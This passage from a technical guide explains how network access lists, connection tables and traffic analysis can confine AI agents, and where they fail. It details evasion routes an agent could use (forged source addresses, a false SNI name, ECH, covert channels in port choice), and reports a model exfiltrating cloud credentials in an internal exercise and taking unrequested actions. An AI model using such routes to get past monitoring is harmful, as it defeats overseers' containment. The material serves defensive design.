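- R3. Permit UDP from 10.1.5.53, port 53, to 10.1.20.0/24, any port.
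- R4. Deny everything.

RST is the flag that aborts a connection. Many switches call this test "established", although it checks only two bits in the packet. The packet that opens a connection has SYN without ACK, so R2 stops the package mirror from opening connections to agents. Without the flag test, any program on the mirror that used port 443 as its source port could connect to every TCP port on the agents' machines.

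If the operator forgets R1, the agent's first packet still reaches the API, but the reply never arrives. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) notes that packets lost at this stage make a service appear unavailable, so someone may look for the fault at the provider. Leaving out the whole second list is harder to notice because everything still works. An outside machine still can't complete a TCP connection to an agent, because the agent's reply would go to an unlisted address and rule 4 would drop it. But single UDP packets would get in, and they could carry data or instructions to a program waiting for them.

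The flag test is coarse because the switch does not track connections. Anyone can set ACK on a packet, and R1 admits it if the addresses and ports fit. An ordinary operating system rejects such a packet, but a program with administrator rights can still read it. UDP does not allow even this test because its header contains only the two ports, a length and a checksum, as APNIC Labs, the research arm of the Asia-Pacific address registry, points out. R3 therefore admits every UDP packet that appears to come from port 53 of the name server, whether or not an agent requested it.

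The outgoing list needs a flag test too if staff log in to the agents' machines. Suppose an administrator connects from 10.1.9.5 to port 22, the usual port for remote login. To let the replies out, the list needs a rule that permits TCP from port 22 on the agents' machines to any port on 10.1.9.5. An agent with administrator rights could then use port 22 as its source port and open connections to every service on the administrator's computer. If the rule also requires the ACK or RST flag, the switch drops the packet that would open such a connection.

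An operator should check that the switch applies the flag test. On Cisco's older switches, if the hardware does not support a field in a port or VLAN list, the switch either rejects the configuration or ignores the field. Cisco's example of an ignored field is a harmless logging option, but if the switch ignored the flag test in a permit rule, the rule would allow much more traffic than it does as written.

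### Connection tables

A stateful filter recognises replies by keeping a table of connections. When the agent's first packet matches rule 1, the filter stores the packet's five values in the table, along with the state of the connection and the time of the last packet. It then admits an incoming packet only if its values match a stored entry with source and destination swapped. For example, it admits a packet from the API to port 51500 but not one to port 51501. The same method works for UDP, where a query to the name server opens a temporary path for the answer. R1 to R3 are unnecessary with a stateful filter.

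The filter also has to decide when to delete an entry. TCP has flags that mark the end of a connection, but UDP has none, so the filter has to use a timer. QUIC does have a closing message, but APNIC Labs (2025) explains that QUIC encrypts its control information, so the filter can't read it. A short timer can break an agent's work. For example, a filter that deletes idle entries after two minutes will drop a model's answer if it takes five minutes and no packets arrive in the meantime. A longer timer avoids this but leaves more entries for finished connections in the table.

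Memory limits how many connections a filter can track. As a rough estimate, Chang and colleagues' figures for the Tofino-2 imply about 26 megabytes of SRAM per pipeline. At 32 bytes per entry, that would hold about 800,000 connections if the chip used the memory for nothing else. A machine sending short packets over a 400-gigabit link could create that many entries in less than two milliseconds. It could do so without forging its address, because 65,536 source ports and 128 addresses in the API's block give 8.4 million combinations that rule 1 permits.

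A filter with a full table can refuse new connections, delete old entries or let packets through unchecked. Refusing is the safe default because it never lets an agent reach anything extra, but one agent could then cut off all the others by filling the table. A limit on the number of entries per machine prevents that. Some firewalls also avoid storing connections that never complete. Izhikevich and colleagues traced one such method to a Juniper patent, in which the firewall answers the first packet itself and contacts the server only after the client completes the handshake. A sender with a forged address normally never sees the firewall's answer, so it cannot complete the handshake.

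Switch access lists are generally stateless, so an operator who wants a connection table usually adds a firewall or filtering software. The table mainly controls return traffic. It makes little difference to what an agent can reach directly, because the same permit rules determine which connections the agent may open.

### Packets without readable ports

The later fragments of a split packet lack port numbers but still have addresses and a protocol number, so a switch can admit them using only those fields. The agents could then send the mirror later fragments of packets meant for any port, but they still couldn't send fragments to a machine outside the list. The safe default is to drop all fragments.

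This causes few problems for TCP, which divides data into pieces that fit the path. Long DNS answers over UDP are more of a problem. A name server can mark such an answer as truncated, and the client then asks again over TCP. These lookups would fail unless the example list had another rule allowing TCP to port 53 of the name server, with a matching return rule. *Study of Post Quantum status of Widely Used Protocols* (2026) warns that the larger handshakes of quantum-resistant encryption may also be fragmented over UDP, and that firewalls may drop the fragments. QUIC's standard forbids this kind of fragmentation, so a correct implementation should spread the handshake over several packets instead.

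In IPv6, optional extension headers can sit between the IP header and the TCP header, and a switch's parser reads only a limited distance into each packet. If the chain of headers is too long, the parser never reaches the ports. The switch should drop such packets, but operators can't assume that it does. According to Cisco's older guide, the switch does not apply access control to IP packets with a header length below the format's minimum of five.

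Encapsulated traffic is one packet inside another. The outer header has the address of a tunnel endpoint, which unpacks the inner packet and sends it on to a destination that the filter has not checked. Many tunnels have their own protocol numbers, and rule 4 drops these because rules 1 to 3 permit only TCP and UDP. An operator who shortens rule 2 to "permit all IP traffic to the mirror" loses this protection. Dropping other protocols rarely causes problems, since on Moore and Papagiannaki's campus everything other than TCP, UDP and ICMP, the protocol for error messages and tests, made up less than 0.1 percent of packets. A tunnel inside a permitted TCP connection looks to the filter like any other connection, but its packets can travel only as far as the permitted destination unless a service there forwards them.

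### Source-address checks

Rule 1 accepts any source address in 10.1.20.0/24, so it does not stop an agent from forging a neighbour's address. If the machine at 10.1.20.40 is also allowed to reach a code-hosting service, the agent at 10.1.20.15 could send packets there using that address, and any log based on addresses would record them as the neighbour's. The replies would normally go to the neighbour, but the agent might divert them with false ARP messages.

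A short port list on the agent's physical socket prevents this:

1. Permit IPv4 from 10.1.20.15 to any destination.
2. Deny everything.

The port list then checks the sender, and the router list checks the destination. If the machine gets its address automatically at startup, the port list also has to permit that exchange, which takes place before the machine has an address.

The return list has the same weakness in the other direction, because R3 permits any packet that appears to come from the name server. The switch can check a packet's source address against its routing table and drop the packet if the route back to that address leads through a different interface. This stops an outside machine from posing as 10.1.5.53. It does not stop another machine in the name server's subnet from doing so, because packets from both machines arrive through the same routed interface.

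### The matching IPv6 list

If the agents don't need IPv6, a single rule that denies all of it is enough. Otherwise the operator has to repeat every restriction. Suppose the agents are in 2001:db8:1:20::/64 and the other machines have IPv6 addresses as well:

1. Permit TCP from 2001:db8:1:20::/64, any port, to the model API at 2001:db8:ff::/64, port 443.
2. Permit TCP from 2001:db8:1:20::/64, any port, to the mirror at 2001:db8:1:5::10, port 443.
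3. Permit UDP from 2001:db8:1:20::/64, any port, to the name server at 2001:db8:1:5::53, port 53.
4. Permit neighbour-discovery messages.
5. Deny everything.

Rule 4 has no counterpart in the IPv4 list. IPv6 machines find each other's hardware addresses with neighbour discovery instead of ARP, and its messages are IPv6 packets, so the list filters them too. Without the rule, an agent's machine may be unable to find its router. The return list must also admit the "packet too big" messages that IPv6 routers send when they drop an oversized packet. Otherwise, connections open normally and then stall when the agent sends a large request. IPv4 has an equivalent message, which the earlier return list should admit for the same reason.

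Source checks are more important in IPv6 because a /64 subnet contains 2^64 addresses. An agent could use a new one for every packet, which would defeat a per-address limit on table entries. A port list that permits only one exact source address prevents this, but many machines regularly change their IPv6 address for privacy, so the operator has to turn off these address changes.

The hardware may also be unable to apply the IPv6 rules exactly. On Cisco's older switches, a lookup key has only 128 bits for an address and its port together, and a full IPv6 address uses all of them. The operator can turn on compression, which removes 16 bits from the address to make room for the port. This loses no information for some address types, but for others the switch can't distinguish addresses that differ only in the missing bits, so a rule meant to permit one address could permit 65,536.

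## What does a header rule guarantee, whatever the payload says?

### The filter as a function

A stateless header filter is a fixed function. Write a packet as a pair (h, m), where h stands for the header fields that the rules use and m for everything else, including the payload. The filter computes

F(h, m) = f(h)

where f(h) is either "permit" or "deny". Since m does not appear on the right-hand side, two packets with the same h always get the same verdict, whatever they carry.

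Let A be the set of headers h for which f(h) is "permit". The rule guarantees that every packet that passes the filter has a header in A, whatever its payload, and therefore whatever program, prompt or model produced it.

In the example list, A is small. Rule 1 permits 128 addresses at one port, and rules 2 and 3 each permit one address at one port, which makes 130 combinations of destination address, protocol and port. Rule 4 denies the rest of the roughly 563 trillion combinations in IPv4, which has 2^32 addresses, each with 65,536 TCP ports and as many UDP ports.

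Within A, however, the filter permits any payload. A full-size packet can carry 1,460 bytes of TCP data, which can take 2^11,680 different values, and rule 1 lets all of them through to the model API.

A stateful filter gives a slightly weaker guarantee. Whether it forwards a packet also depends on the headers and timing of earlier packets, but not on any payload.

### Four conditions

The function only describes what a working filter does with the packets it receives. To conclude anything about where an agent's traffic can go, an operator needs four conditions:

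1. Every path out of the agent's environment crosses the filter.
2. The agent cannot gain another machine's permissions by forging its source address.
3. The rules stay as the operator wrote them.
4. The hardware applies the rules as written.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) states similar requirements for any mechanism that watches a program and stops it before a forbidden step. The mechanism must have a correct and complete record of the program's steps and follow its own rules, and the program must be unable to alter those rules.

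The first condition is easy to break by accident. Pirch and colleagues warn that an attacker can bypass a restricted channel through another that the operator left open. Of the four popular agent programs they examined, only NemoClaw had full network filtering. IronClaw had a list of permitted web addresses for its tools, and the other two had no filtering. A switch can filter everything that leaves through the machine's cable, including traffic from tools that ignore the agent program's own settings, but it cannot filter traffic from a wireless adapter in the same machine or from a tool that runs on a different machine with its own permissions.

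Tools can also move after the operator has placed the filter. Anthropic first ran Claude Cowork's local tool servers inside its virtual machine but later moved them to the user's computer, partly because some of them had to work with other programs there. A filter around the virtual machine would have stopped covering those tools after the move, while a filter on a switch outside the computer would have kept covering them.

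The second condition matters only if the rules treat machines differently, for example by letting a neighbouring machine also reach a code-hosting service. In that case, the port list on the agent's own socket, described earlier, meets the condition.

The third condition depends on who can reach the management plane (the software and connections used to change a switch's rules). The full tables and compressed IPv6 addresses described earlier are cases where the fourth condition fails. Even if all four hold, the operator may have written the wrong rules. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism assumed an honest policy author and none dealt with mistakes in the policy.

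### The reach graph

A graph makes the difference between direct and indirect reach precise. Each machine or service is a node, and an arrow runs from X to Y if a request to X can make X send something to Y or change something there. The agent has an arrow to each node it can contact itself, and these nodes are its direct reach. Its indirect reach is every other node it can get to by following arrows.

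Suppose that the services in the example list behave as follows:

| Permitted destination | Arrows onward | Who controls them |
|---|---|---|
| Name server, 10.1.5.53 | Name servers of outside domains, which it asks about names it does not know | The company |
| Package mirror, 10.1.5.10 | A public package registry, from which it fetches missing packages | The company |
| Model API, 203.0.113.128/25 | Websites that it fetches on request, and other customers' accounts | The API provider |

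The first step from the agent reaches three services. The second adds the registry, the outside name servers, the websites and the other accounts. If one of the websites has a form that sends email, the third step adds mailboxes. The search ends when a step adds no new nodes.

The access list determines only the first step. If the company sets its name server to answer only for the names the agents need, and its mirror to serve only the packages already stored there, most of the arrows in the table disappear. The access list still has the same four rules and permits the same 130 combinations, so agents at two companies with identical lists can have very different indirect reach. The arrows from the model API remain, since only the provider can remove them.

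A router access list does not filter traffic within the agent subnet, so an agent may be able to reach more machines directly than the list suggests. If a neighbouring machine accepts requests from the agent and is allowed to contact a code-hosting service, the agent can reach that service through the neighbour, even though the list would drop packets the agent sent there itself. A port access list that blocks traffic between the agents stops the agent from contacting the neighbour directly.

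A path in the graph shows only that an effect is possible. For example, the agent may send the public registry nothing but a package name. A complete graph would therefore give an outer limit on what the agent can affect. Drawing one is difficult because providers add functions to their services without asking customers. A later section describes agents that used such functions.

### Lampson's confinement problem

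The theory behind this graph goes back to Lampson (1973), who asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without the data reaching the program's owner. If the program gives wrong results, the customer has evidence of it, but a leak usually leaves none. Anthropic describes the same difficulty with agents. If hostile text steers an agent into sending data out through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

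Lampson's simplest solution was "total isolation", in which the confined program may not call any other program. The network equivalent is an access list that contains only rule 4. Lampson considered total isolation impractical, and it would be for the example agents because they could not reach their model.

A second rule, "transitivity", lets a confined program call another program, but if the customer does not trust the called program, they have to confine it too. Trusting a program here means believing that it will not leak the data or help a confined program leak it.

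An operator can apply this rule by following the arrows in the reach graph. At each node, the operator either trusts the service and stops there, or restricts where the service can send data and checks the nodes that remain. The company can restrict its own mirror and name server, but it has to trust the model API because it cannot restrict that service. This is a lot to ask, since in the Cowork incident the provider was honest and its file storage still passed data to an attacker.

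Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, because it could otherwise collect data during one call and hand it over during another. Agents often have such memory. Anthropic notes that a growing share of what its agents work with persists between sessions, in memory files, shared folders and the saved state of scheduled tasks. Suppose an agent handles confidential files on Monday under a strict list and saves notes, then does web research on Tuesday under a broader list. Every packet complies with the list in force that day, but Monday's data can still leave on Tuesday. To prevent this, the operator has to delete the notes or keep the strict list for as long as they exist.

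Some leaks use channels that nobody intended for communication, which Lampson called "covert channels". For example, one program varies how heavily it uses the computer, and a second program reads the message from changes in the system's speed. Packet headers can serve the same purpose. For each connection to the model API, an agent with administrator rights can choose among 65,536 source ports and 128 destination addresses, so the choice can encode 16 + 7 = 23 bits. The API provider gains nothing from this because it receives the payload anyway. But someone watching the link beyond the switch could read a 256-bit key from the headers of 12 connections, even if they cannot decrypt the payload.

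Lampson's remedy is to let the customer determine what goes into such a channel. Here, the operator could permit only one of the API's addresses and have another device replace the source ports with ones it selects. Timing would still carry some information. If closing a channel completely would take too many resources, Lampson suggests limiting how much data it can carry.

### What a monitor can enforce

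Lampson's rules were informal, and Schneider later worked out mathematically what a monitor can enforce. His analysis covers every mechanism that watches the steps of a running program and stops the program before it breaks a policy, and he names firewalls as one example. Such a monitor can base its decisions only on the steps the program has taken so far, not on what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances.

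The monitor can therefore enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions. Whether an execution (one complete run of the program) complies must depend on that execution alone. Once an execution violates the policy, no later step can make it comply. And every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and each requires that some bad thing never happen. An allowlist is a safety property in which the bad thing is a packet with a header outside A crossing the switch.

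Schneider's monitors halt the program, whereas a switch drops the packet and the agent keeps running. This difference doesn't affect an allowlist's guarantee, because the filter checks each packet separately.

Several monitors in a row enforce all of their safety policies, so a packet that has to pass both a port list and a router list satisfies both. Forbidding more can never break a safety property, so an operator can tighten a list without weakening its guarantee. Even a list that permits nothing, and is therefore useless, satisfies every safety property.

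Policies about the flow of information are different. Suppose that an agent knows a secret, namely whether its company is about to be sold, and asks the weather service for a forecast for either Paris or Rome. An honest agent picks the city from the user's travel plans, which have nothing to do with the sale. Over many runs, all four combinations occur:

| | Asks about Paris | Asks about Rome |
|---|---|---|
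| Company will be sold | possible | possible |
| Company will not be sold | possible | possible |

A leaking agent asks about Paris if the company will be sold and about Rome if it will not. Only two of the four combinations of secret and city now occur, so anyone who knows the code can learn the secret from the request. But each of the leaking agent's runs could also have come from the honest agent. A monitor that watches one run must either permit both of these combinations, and so permit the leak, or block some of the honest agent's requests. The leak is the correlation between secret and city, which appears only when several runs are compared. Schneider uses the same kind of argument to show that information-flow policies are not safety properties in general.

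A monitor that could read every word of the requests would face the same choice, so this limit does not come from encryption or the simplicity of switch hardware. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed a theory of policies that apply to sets of executions, including secure information flow. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, surveys ways to specify and check such policies by analysing how several executions relate. In the example, an operator could run the agent with different secrets and compare its requests. Language models often give different outputs for the same input, though, so it could take many runs to tell a leak from ordinary variation.

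A monitor can still prevent a leak by enforcing a stricter policy. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send any messages after it has read a file. Schneider adds that this works only if the monitor's definition of sending includes every way the program can send a message. An allowlist is such a policy for the destinations it denies, because no information can flow directly to a machine that receives no packets. It does not restrict the flow of information to permitted destinations.

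A stateless filter can enforce even fewer policies than Schneider's monitors in general, because it stores nothing about earlier packets. *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) classifies monitors by how much they store about a program's past actions. Monitors that store nothing form the weakest class and can enforce only policies of the form "every action belongs to a fixed set", which for a header filter is the set A.

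One policy outside this class is the "Chinese Wall", which bars a consultant who has seen one client's data from seeing a competitor's. Suppose an agent may contact either of two clients' file servers, X or Y, but not both. The filter has to permit first contact with either server, so both must be in A. But then it also permits contact with X followed by contact with Y. Fong shows that a monitor can enforce this policy if it remembers which actions it has already permitted, even if it doesn't remember their order. An operator could get the same effect with a program that removes Y from the access list as soon as the agent contacts X. That program would then hold the memory, and it would have to update the list before the agent could open its second connection.

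A header filter treats all packets with the same header as the same action. A proxy that reads the requests could permit forecasts and refuse file uploads, even if, like the filter, it had no memory of earlier traffic.

### Fixed rules and probabilistic defences

Training a model to refuse hostile instructions also reduces the risk that an agent sends data out, but only with some probability. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt them as they went, about 5 to 6 percent succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 0.1 percent chance, the figure would be

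1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 9.5 percent

Rounding alone could explain the difference, since a single-attempt rate of 0.05 percent would give about 5 percent. Older figures show more clearly that attempts are not independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would have been about 38 percent within ten and 99 percent within 100. A likely explanation is that some attacks work almost every time and others almost never, so the average is a poor guide to the risk from a particular attack.

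Newer models resist these attacks better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Zero successes in 129 independent trials would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The article also reports that in a general Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8, and that OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

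Supervision is also probabilistic. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of its permission requests, and paid less attention as they saw more of them. An automatic check that the company built to reduce these requests catches about 83 percent of actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

In an internal Anthropic exercise, Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 runs, which shows how badly an average can mislead. Anthropic explains that its defences inside the model rely on what the user wants, and here the user had entered the instructions personally, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. It adds that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing. Anthropic therefore concluded that only limits on the environment hold in such a case.

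With the example allowlist in place, the agent's first packet to the outside server would have matched only rule 4 in all 25 runs. The TCP connection would not have opened, and TCP sends no data until it does, so the credentials would not have left the machine in that request. The prompt told Claude to encode them, which might have hidden them from a scanner that looks for passwords but would not have affected a header filter. The same allowlist would every time have let through an upload to a permitted service, as in the Cowork incident.

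A fixed rule has no miss rate, but any gap in it is open on every attempt. Denylists tend to have many gaps. Rashidi describes a test in which a language model looked for ways around 1,709 real denylists of computer commands. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of the lists proved fragile. A header allowlist is less exposed to this problem, partly because it blocks everything not listed and partly because an IPv4 address has only one form in a packet header, whereas a command can often be written in many ways.

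Rashidi also points out that fixed rules determine whether an action is permitted but not whether anybody wants it at that moment. In one experiment that Rashidi cites, Claude Code never took unrequested actions when the prompt stated which actions the user had authorised. When the researchers removed that statement, it took such actions in 17.1 percent of cases, all of them within its permissions. An allowlist cannot stop an unrequested action at a permitted destination, so the operator still depends on the model's training, supervision, or a proxy that can read the request.

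## What does encryption hide from filters, and what stays visible?

Encryption scrambles a packet's payload but leaves its addresses, protocol number and ports readable. A header filter never reads the payload, so it works the same whether or not an agent encrypts its traffic.

Encryption does limit filters that read more of the packet than addresses and ports. A scanner that searches payloads for passwords can't find them in encrypted traffic unless a proxy decrypts it first. A firewall that checks server names still works on most connections because clients usually send the name before encryption begins, though there has been a standard way to hide it since March 2026.

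### What each protocol hides

A TLS connection starts with a ClientHello message, in which the client lists the encryption methods it supports. The message normally also contains the server's name, in the Server Name Indication (SNI) field, because one machine may host many websites and has to pick the right certificate. According to *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues (2026), TLS 1.3 encrypts most of the handshake, including the server's certificate, but not the SNI.

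QUIC has TLS 1.3 built in and encrypts the ClientHello, but anyone on the path can work out the key from the packet itself. A firewall can therefore still read the server name, with some extra work.

Ordinary DNS queries are unencrypted, so they reveal the destination's name before the connection starts. A client can hide the name from devices along the path, though not from the DNS server, by sending its queries over TLS, HTTPS or QUIC. In the example network, the agents may only query the company's own name server, so the company can log every name they look up there. Rule 4 drops encrypted queries to any outside DNS server.

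Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the server name in the handshake itself.

| Protocol | Hidden on the path | Still visible | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | Data, server certificate | Server name, size of each encrypted record | Standard since 2018, in all major browsers |
| QUIC | Data, certificate, most control information | UDP ports, connection identifiers, server name | Standard since 2021, with 21 percent of Cloudflare's requests in 2025 |
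| Encrypted DNS | Names in queries, and the answers | Address and port of the DNS server | Standards since 2016 (TLS), 2018 (HTTPS) and 2022 (QUIC) |
| ECH | Server name, list of application protocols | Server address, a substitute name | Proposed standard since March 2026, on 8 percent of 13.4 million domains in early 2025 |

In every row, the IP addresses and ports remain visible.

### Filtering by server name

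Suppose the company adds a firewall that permits only the names api.model.example and mirror.corp.example. When an agent opens a TCP connection, the firewall has to let the opening packets through because they contain no name. It then waits for the ClientHello, reads the SNI field and cuts the connection if the name is not on its list. Sometimes it has to reassemble this message from several packets, because the keys for quantum-resistant encryption are large.

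A switch with an allowlist allows or blocks a connection at its first packet. With the name filter alone, an agent's opening packets could reach any server, and the agent could encode a little data in its choice of source port.

A bigger weakness is that the client chooses what to write in the SNI field. An agent could connect to an attacker's server at 198.51.100.77 and write api.model.example in the ClientHello, and the server can ignore the name and answer anyway. The server's certificate might reveal the mismatch, but TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate. The firewall therefore allows the connection because the name is permitted, whereas the example access list drops the first packet because the address is not listed.

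Ordinary software fills in the true name automatically, so a name filter catches most mistakes and many simple prompt injections. It does not stop an agent or an attacker's script that deliberately sets a false name, which takes only one option in common command-line tools. A name filter is still a useful addition to an access list because it can distinguish two websites at the same address, as long as the client sends the true name.

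### What Encrypted Client Hello changes

To use Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), a client needs an encryption key that the hosting provider publishes, usually in DNS. The client uses this key to encrypt a ClientHello containing the true server name, then puts it inside an outer ClientHello that names only the provider's public-facing server. Anyone watching the connection can tell which provider the client is contacting, but not which of the provider's websites.

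*The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* (Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2025 scan of 13.4 million domains that found ECH keys for 1.1 million. Cloudflare ran 99.99 percent of the domains with keys, and more than a million domains could share the outer name cloudflare-ech.com. The scan looked for keys in DNS, so it missed servers that support ECH without publishing their keys there. *Towards a Complete View of Encrypted Client Hello Deployments* identifies Meta as a second large ECH operator.

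About one in five Firefox users made at least one ECH connection a day in mid-2025. Agents probably use ECH less, because their tools often rely on programming libraries instead of a browser. Many of these libraries depend on OpenSSL, which has supported ECH only since version 4.0. Ristić (2026), in *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?*, expects this version to take some years to spread. An agent that wanted to hide a server's name could already write its own client in Go, whose standard library supports ECH.

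An operator who depends on server names has several ways to respond:

- **Turn ECH off on the agents' machines.** Rescorla and colleagues mention this option for managed company networks, but an agent with administrator rights could turn it back on.
- **Remove the keys from DNS answers.** The company's name server can do this, and ordinary clients then send the true name in the open. An agent could still use a key that it obtained some other way.
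- **Block the outer name.** Russia blocks connections that name cloudflare-ech.com, as Hajda and colleagues report. The standard forbids clients to retry with an unencrypted name after such a failure, so the connection simply fails.

Blocking every ClientHello that contains the ECH field would cause far more disruption, because browsers put a dummy version of the field into ordinary connections so that real uses don't stand out. In Firefox's data, there were about 60 billion dummies and 180 million real uses a day, more than 300 dummies for each real use.

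The outer name is no more reliable than the SNI. Rescorla and colleagues make it optional for a server to check that this name matches the one its provider published. Hajda and colleagues found 11 ECH configurations that gave google.com as the public name, although the servers were on Amazon's network in Tokyo and at the hosting company Hetzner in Helsinki. A firewall that permits google.com by name could let an agent reach these servers, while a switch that permits only Google's addresses would block the traffic.

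### What a switch can record

Many switches can keep a flow record for each flow, with its five header values, its start and end times, and the number of packets and bytes. The switch exports these records to a separate machine for storage and analysis. Formats include Cisco's NetFlow and IPFIX, an open standard. An agent's call to the model API might produce these two records:

| Field | Outgoing | Incoming |
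|---|---|---|
| Source | 10.1.20.15, port 51500 | 203.0.113.200, port 443 |
| Destination | 203.0.113.200, port 443 | 10.1.20.15, port 51500 |
| Protocol | TCP | TCP |
| Start and end | 14:02:07 to 14:02:55 | 14:02:07 to 14:02:55 |
| Packets | 212 | 640 |
| Bytes | 48,300 | 391,000 |

Even when the traffic is encrypted, the operator can see that the agent exchanged data with the model API for 48 seconds and received about eight times as much as it sent.

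A flow record normally contains only totals. To get the size and arrival time of every packet, an operator has to copy the traffic to a capture machine, which takes much more storage. That machine can also read each ClientHello. The pattern of options in a ClientHello often identifies the software library that opened the connection. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) lists JA3 and JA4 as two common methods for this fingerprinting.

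### Inferring topics and tasks from encrypted traffic

Language models generate text in small pieces called tokens, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. Common encryption methods add a fixed number of bytes to each message, so a longer token produces a longer encrypted record. Someone watching the traffic can therefore infer something about the text from the sizes of the records and the pauses between them.

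In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the sizes and timings of encrypted records are enough to recognise a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models from major providers. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the record sizes and timings, holding back a fifth of the money-laundering questions for testing. They scored each classifier by its precision (the share of alerts that are correct), averaged over all levels of recall (the share of target conversations found). The best classifier scored above 97 percent for 17 of the 28 models and 71 percent for the most resistant one.

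Three countermeasures helped somewhat. On GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect, adding random padding lowered the attack's score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent, sending five tokens at a time lowered it from 98.2 to 94.8 percent, and inserting fake packets lowered it from 98.1 to 93.3 percent. Fake packets also doubled or tripled the traffic. For most other models tested, sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, after McDonald and Bar Or had collected their data.

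Agents produce more varied traffic patterns than chatbots because they also run tools. An agent that generates an image, for example, sends text, pauses, then transfers a large burst of data. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) counted packets and bytes in short time slices of the traffic between users and agents. Their classifier distinguished five kinds of behaviour with 94.1 percent accuracy and identified the right agent out of 50 with 86.7 percent accuracy.

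Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, extended this to groups of agents working together. They identified which of ten kinds of task a group was doing with up to 90.7 percent accuracy. With traffic from only one agent in the group, accuracy was still 66.5 or 78 percent, depending on how the agents were organised. Accuracy fell from 83 to 52 percent when a classifier trained on one form of organisation was tested on the other. The classifier only had to choose among tasks it had already seen, which is easier than classifying traffic on a real network.

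The same experiments suggest that flow records lose much of this information. When Pouryousef and colleagues tried to identify which of ten models had produced a response, the sizes of packet bursts gave 87 percent accuracy. The total size of the response gave only 23 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

The domains an agent visits can also reveal what its user asked. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that visit 70 to 140 domains to answer a single question. From the domains and the timing of the visits, they recovered over 73 percent of the functional and subject content of users' prompts, by their own measure. They assumed the observer could see server names, which ECH and encrypted DNS would hide. An agent with only three permitted destinations reveals far less this way.

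In one comparison, agent traffic was harder to classify than traffic between the components of ordinary cloud software. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) applied the same method to both, with nine classes for each, and reported 66 percent accuracy for agents and 92 percent for the ordinary software.

### From activity to intent

Recognising a topic or task is different from recognising a harmful purpose. A student, a bank employee and a criminal might all ask whether money laundering is legal, and their encrypted traffic would look much the same.

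Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, directly tested whether traffic analysis could detect harmful activity. They recorded 3,114 agent runs on 20 tasks, three of them malicious: attacking a website, writing malicious code and escaping from a sandbox. They hid the IP addresses and tried 13 existing traffic-analysis methods on 209 test runs, 20 of which were malicious. All 13 methods were more than 90 percent accurate, but labeling every run harmless would have been 90.4 percent accurate. Seven of the methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs.

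Four detection methods caught nearly all the website attacks but none of the runs that wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox. Li and colleagues explain that website attacks involve scanning and repeated requests, which are visible in the traffic. In the traffic, writing malicious code looks like writing any other code, because the difference is in the text, which encryption hides. Some other methods did fairly well on all three tasks, so the traffic still contains some signs of misuse.

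Even a much better detector would struggle if harmful traffic is rare. Suppose that 1 flow in 100,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 99 percent of harmful flows and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of 10 million flows:

| | Flows | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |

The share of alerts that are correct is

99 ÷ (99 + 99,999) ≈ 0.1 percent

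At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take one person more than 1,000 eight-hour days. If the detector blocked flows automatically, it would interrupt about 1,000 harmless flows for every harmful one it stopped.

One of the better methods in Li and colleagues' test caught 85 percent of malicious runs and wrongly flagged 1.1 percent of harmless ones. If 1 run in 100,000 were malicious, about 0.08 percent of the method's alerts would be correct.

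For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector in the example could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless flows. Showing this accuracy would take about 300,000 harmless test cases with no false alarms, while Li and colleagues had 189 harmless test runs.

*Whisper Leak* seems to contradict this, since it projects 100 percent precision for 17 models even with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target. But this applies only to settings where the classifier finds 5 to 20 percent of the targets, and a single error can change the projection greatly. For OpenAI's o1-mini, precision drops from 100 to 10.5 percent when the classifier has to find half of the targets, which is what one false alarm in about 2,340 unrelated test questions would produce. Even if a test of that size produces no false alarms, the actual false alarm rate could be up to about 0.13 percent. At that rate, a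 classifier that finds 20 percent of the targets would have a precision of only about 1.5 percent. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise reading these projections conservatively.

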